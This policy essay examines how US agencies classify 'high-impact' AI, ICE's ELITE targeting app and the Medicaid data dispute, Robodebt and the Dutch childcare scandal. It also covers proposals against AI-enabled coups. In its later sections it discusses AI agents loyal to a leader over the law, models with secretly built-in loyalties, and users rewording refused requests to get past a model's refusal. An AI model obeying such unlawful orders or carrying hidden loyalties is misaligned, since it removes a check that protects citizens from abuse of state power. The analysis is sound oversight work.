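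The two memoranda from the White House budget office (OMB) show a narrower change. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) already defined AI that affects rights as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision. It applied a looser test to a list of uses that agencies had to presume were risky, including identifying suspects, monitoring social media and tracking people's locations. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) limits the presumption to listed uses in which AI is a principal basis for the decision. An official therefore has to answer the hard question of whether AI is a principal basis before the presumption applies, so the presumption has little effect.

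The choice between "a" and "the" also matters. An arrest can have several principal bases, such as a witness, a fingerprint and an address, so AI that supplies one of them could meet the official definition. If an agency instead asks whether AI was *the* principal basis, it can exclude almost any system that an officer uses alongside other evidence.

Brookings could match 207 AI uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 to entries in the 2025 inventory. Agencies kept 175 in the high-impact group and downgraded 32, more than half of them because AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Such a model could matter a great deal without being the recorded basis of any decision, because people may never look at the threats it ranks lowest. Agencies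 moved another eight uses into the high-impact group, including some in medical diagnosis and billing.

Not all of this leniency comes from the new wording. Just Security reported that Homeland Security had already exempted some uses under the Biden rules because a person reviewed the output. Under OMB's 2025 memorandum, AI can count as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but the department still gives human review as a reason for excluding systems. Of the 238 uses in its latest inventory, it rated 55 as high-impact and decided that another 49 were not, after first presuming they were.

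For uses that do qualify, the public often can't see what precautions an agency took. Brookings found gaps in more than 85 percent of the entries for systems in operation. Timing may partly explain these gaps, because OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to document their precautions, and Homeland Security published its inventory in January. The next inventories will be a fairer test. After the deadline, an agency has to stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small pilots, intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

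The 2024 rules told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, with exceptions for cases such as active investigations. The 2025 rules omit this requirement from their list of required precautions. They keep a right to human review and appeal where appropriate, but people are unlikely to challenge an AI system they don't know about.

### ELITE and the Medicaid file

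ICE's ELITE app shows how much can depend on this classification. Palantir supplied the app, which has operated since June 2025. Its language models extract addresses from messy documents such as criminal records and warrants, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. The department ruled that the app is not high-impact because its output is "limited to normalized address data" and officers check it before they act.

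ICE's user guide describes a much broader tool. Hendrix reports that the tool maps possible deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be right. Officers can use the map to choose neighbourhoods for raids. The news site 404 Media, which obtained the guide, found that the addresses come from the federal health department, among other sources. Fortune (2026) named Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as one of those sources.

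The two descriptions are compatible, because OMB's rules cover only the part of a system that relies on AI. The language model has a narrow job in ELITE, and much of the app's power comes from combining databases, which doesn't require frontier AI. A rule about AI can therefore miss most of what makes the system intrusive. But the department's reasoning about addresses is weak. Officers who rely on a wrong address may go to the wrong home, so the extracted address may well be a principal basis for where they go.

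The main legal challenge concerns the data. More than 20 Democratic attorneys general sued over an agreement to share Medicaid records with ICE. In December 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, allowed health officials to share home addresses, birth dates and some other details of people without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Chhabria paused the sharing of data for immigration enforcement in late May, after the government admitted it had gone beyond the court's order.

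ICE was supposed to delete the Medicaid file, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). In July the government admitted that health officials had sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted the new copy, then found that half a dozen users still had the original. It had also sent the January data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir says the data has since been deleted. An ICE official told the court it was hard to promise that staff had found every version.

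Human carelessness caused these errors, and NHPR did not report that ICE had loaded the file into ELITE. But ELITE makes such a file much more useful, because an agency that already has software for turning records into targets can use new data within days. A court can order deletion but must rely on the agency to find the copies.

The courts have not settled how much data ICE may have. In a later order, the judge told 22 states and the government to agree on what his injunction covers, because he was unsure how it applied to people protected from deportation after arriving as children (Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*). A New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' details with Homeland Security and other agencies, ruling that the non-profits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block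 HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). 404 Media reported that the legal group Just Futures Law is suing to obtain ICE's contracts with Palantir and its training material.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much damage a government can do with software far simpler than frontier AI. The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated any difference between the result and the income a person had reported as a possible debt.

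A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The scheme would have averaged the year's A$26,000 into A$1,000 a fortnight and treated the A$13,000 assigned to the months without work as hidden income.

Officials had previously checked such discrepancies by hand. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. By late 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as staff had handled in a year. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not comply with the law. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

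The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros because officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error such as a missing signature. From 2013 the authority used a statistical model to choose applications for review, and a non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who reviewed these applications were not told why the model had picked each one. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

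Neither scheme used anything like a modern language model, and better AI might have prevented some of the errors. A current model could read payslips and calculate income for each fortnight. But a more accurate model would not have changed the harshest features, which were policy choices. Australia put the burden of proof on the recipient, and the Dutch authority treated small mistakes as grounds for full repayment.

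Frontier AI differs from the software, but it can place much the same burdens on people. The state can produce an accusation with almost no effort, while the person accused can need weeks to answer it, so the state has little reason to be careful unless it faces consequences for false accusations. Human review does little good if the reviewer can't see the reasons for a decision, and a language model can make this worse by writing a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

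### Officials who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to keep the state running, and that these people can stop a coup by refusing. If AI could do their work, a small group would need far less cooperation. The danger would be greatest if the systems were loyal to a leader rather than the law, if someone had secretly built in another loyalty, or if only a few people had access to the strongest models.

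Simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter. If each person who receives an unlawful order has an independent chance *r* of refusing or exposing it, then:

chance that nobody resists = (1 − r)^number of people

If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of resisting an order, one that needs 100 people has only a 0.6 percent chance of meeting no resistance. If automation cuts the number to five, that chance rises to 77 percent. Replacing the other 95 people with copies of one AI model would not restore the lost protection, because the copies would tend to make the same choice.

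Real people are less independent than the formula assumes. They fear punishment, copy their colleagues and follow superiors, and a leader can pick loyalists. Still, reluctance sometimes matters. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament, but 190 lawmakers managed to vote against the decree within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

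Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are less encouraging, because lawyers inside both governments warned that officials were acting unlawfully and both schemes continued. However, the warnings left a written record that later inquiries could use, and an automated process might not leave one.

This argument applies mainly to police forces, armies and agencies that can detain people or take their money. Officials who use an assistant to draft letters can still refuse an order. Even ELITE leaves arrests to officers, though it reduces the number of people who prepare them and who might object. Maven also reportedly leaves the final decision to a human. The coup scenario requires AI that can replace most of the people who carry out orders, and no government has that yet.

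### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One proposed answer is to train AI to refuse orders that a conscientious official would refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call this *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but disregard the law, and argue that governments in particular should not use them.

This would work best against blatant orders, such as to arrest members of parliament before a vote. It would work less well in a case like the Medicaid dispute, in which some sharing was legal and the judge was unsure whom his order covered. An agent preparing the file would have needed to know each person's immigration status and the latest ruling. An agent might also see only one harmless-looking step of an unlawful plan, such as merging two spreadsheets.

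A government may also be able to get a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had good reasons to give Britain's testers models without their usual hacking safeguards, but this shows that a company can supply such a version. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and GSA's new contract clause overrides conflicting company policies. A legal duty to use only law-following AI would be harder to bargain away than a supplier's policy, but an administration planning to break the law might ignore that duty too.

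Another weakness is that a user can reword a request that an AI agent has refused, or start a new session, whereas a soldier who refuses an order will remember it and may warn others. Refusals would be a stronger check if the system automatically reported them to an outside inspector, though the inspector would soon learn to ignore them if false alarms were frequent.

### Records that a court can open

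Courts could also oversee automated agencies through complete logs of what officials asked, which records the system used and what it did next. In the Medicaid case, the states learned about the file's movements from sworn declarations and documents that the government had to hand over. With a reliable log of every copy, ICE would not have had to search for the file person by person.

The agency must not be able to edit or delete the log, so another body should hold a copy. The log would contain sensitive information and need strong security. A judge would also see it only if somebody brought a case, and people are unlikely to do that unless they suspect that the government has harmed them. In the New York case, better records might not have helped the non-profits, because they lost on whether the harm was irreparable. Courts can also take months to rule, which is probably too slow to stop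 a coup, although they could still correct a benefits scheme.

### Auditors and legislatures with their own AI

Davidson and colleagues want access to powerful AI spread across several institutions, which would also ease Vaintrob's worry about power shifting within government. An auditor could read a million messages between officials for the same $500 that an agency spends to read a million messages from the public. Auditors could check for staff who looked up a former partner, or for quotas that rewarded rejecting claims.

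Auditors still need a right to the records and enough independence to publish what they find. Hendrix reports that the civil rights office Homeland Security had relied on to check its AI has been severely diminished under the Trump administration, and software cannot make up for that loss. Auditors who bought the same model as the agency could also miss the same problems, and Vaintrob notes that someone could subtly shape a system to favour a particular agenda. Auditors, like regulators, would therefore need a model from a different supplier.

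This remedy still has a practical advantage over AI that refuses orders, because auditors can start with today's models and ordinary documents. A legislature could begin with Homeland Security's justifications for deciding that 49 AI uses were not high-impact. A few people could read them all in less than a week without using AI.

### Limits by type of use

Slowing all adoption would be a blunt remedy. It would delay harmless letter-writing tools, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, which relied on arithmetic division, and it would do little about ELITE, whose language models have a simple task. A general delay would keep more employees who could object to unlawful orders, and it doesn't depend on agencies classifying their systems honestly. But a government could get most of that benefit by automating slowly only where officials can detain people, use force on them or take away their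 income.

Limits on particular uses address the concern better, but their wording matters. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. A police force can avoid the ban by adding other evidence, much as an American agency can argue that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Vaintrob wants rules to separate low-risk from high-risk uses clearly, and criticises vague categories such as "rights impacting".

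A firmer rule would set requirements that an outsider can check. It could list the databases an agency may combine, and require a named official to read the original record before anyone loses a benefit or their freedom. Chhabria's December order partly did this by listing the details that officials could share. It failed because people sent the wrong file, so the health department should also have software that removes forbidden records before a transfer. Someone outside the agency should decide which uses are high-impact, or at least be able to overrule the agency's decision.

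Such limits would have to apply to each task as well as to the product, because an officer can use a chat assistant approved for drafting emails to summarise a seized phone. Legal limits would do little to stop a leader who was already willing to break the law. The number of people needed to carry out an order matters more in that case, which supports limits on automating armed forces and police even where the AI is more accurate than people.

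### Tests of the safeguards

Researchers could easily test Homeland Security's claim that officers check ELITE's output. In a training exercise, they could give officers 200 invented case files, 50 with wrong addresses, and count how many errors the officers caught before planning a visit. If officers missed most of the errors, the extracted address would in practice be a principal basis for action. The department could also publish how often officers reject or correct a real lead. Independent lawyers could classify the 49 excluded uses without seeing the department's conclusions. If they rated most of the uses as high-impact, that would be a strong reason to stop letting agencies classify their own uses.

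The Medicaid dispute allows a rough comparison of states with and without a legal limit. The injunction covers only the states that sued, so researchers could check whether eligible immigrants and their citizen children left Medicaid faster in the others. The states differ politically, so researchers would need to compare enrolment trends from before the data sharing began. News of the improper transfers could also have frightened people in the protected states, so a small difference might mean that the limit failed to reassure them.

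Testing the argument about refusal requires a different experiment. Researchers could give officials and AI agents the same simulated orders, some lawful, some plainly unlawful and some in between, with each unlawful plan split into steps that look harmless. They would count how often each group wrongly obeyed or wrongly refused, then let the person giving the orders try again. If the agents refused at least as reliably as officials even after repeated attempts, automation would remove less of the existing check than Davidson and colleagues fear. If the agents obeyed unlawful orders after a few rewordings, governments would have good reason to keep people in those jobs.
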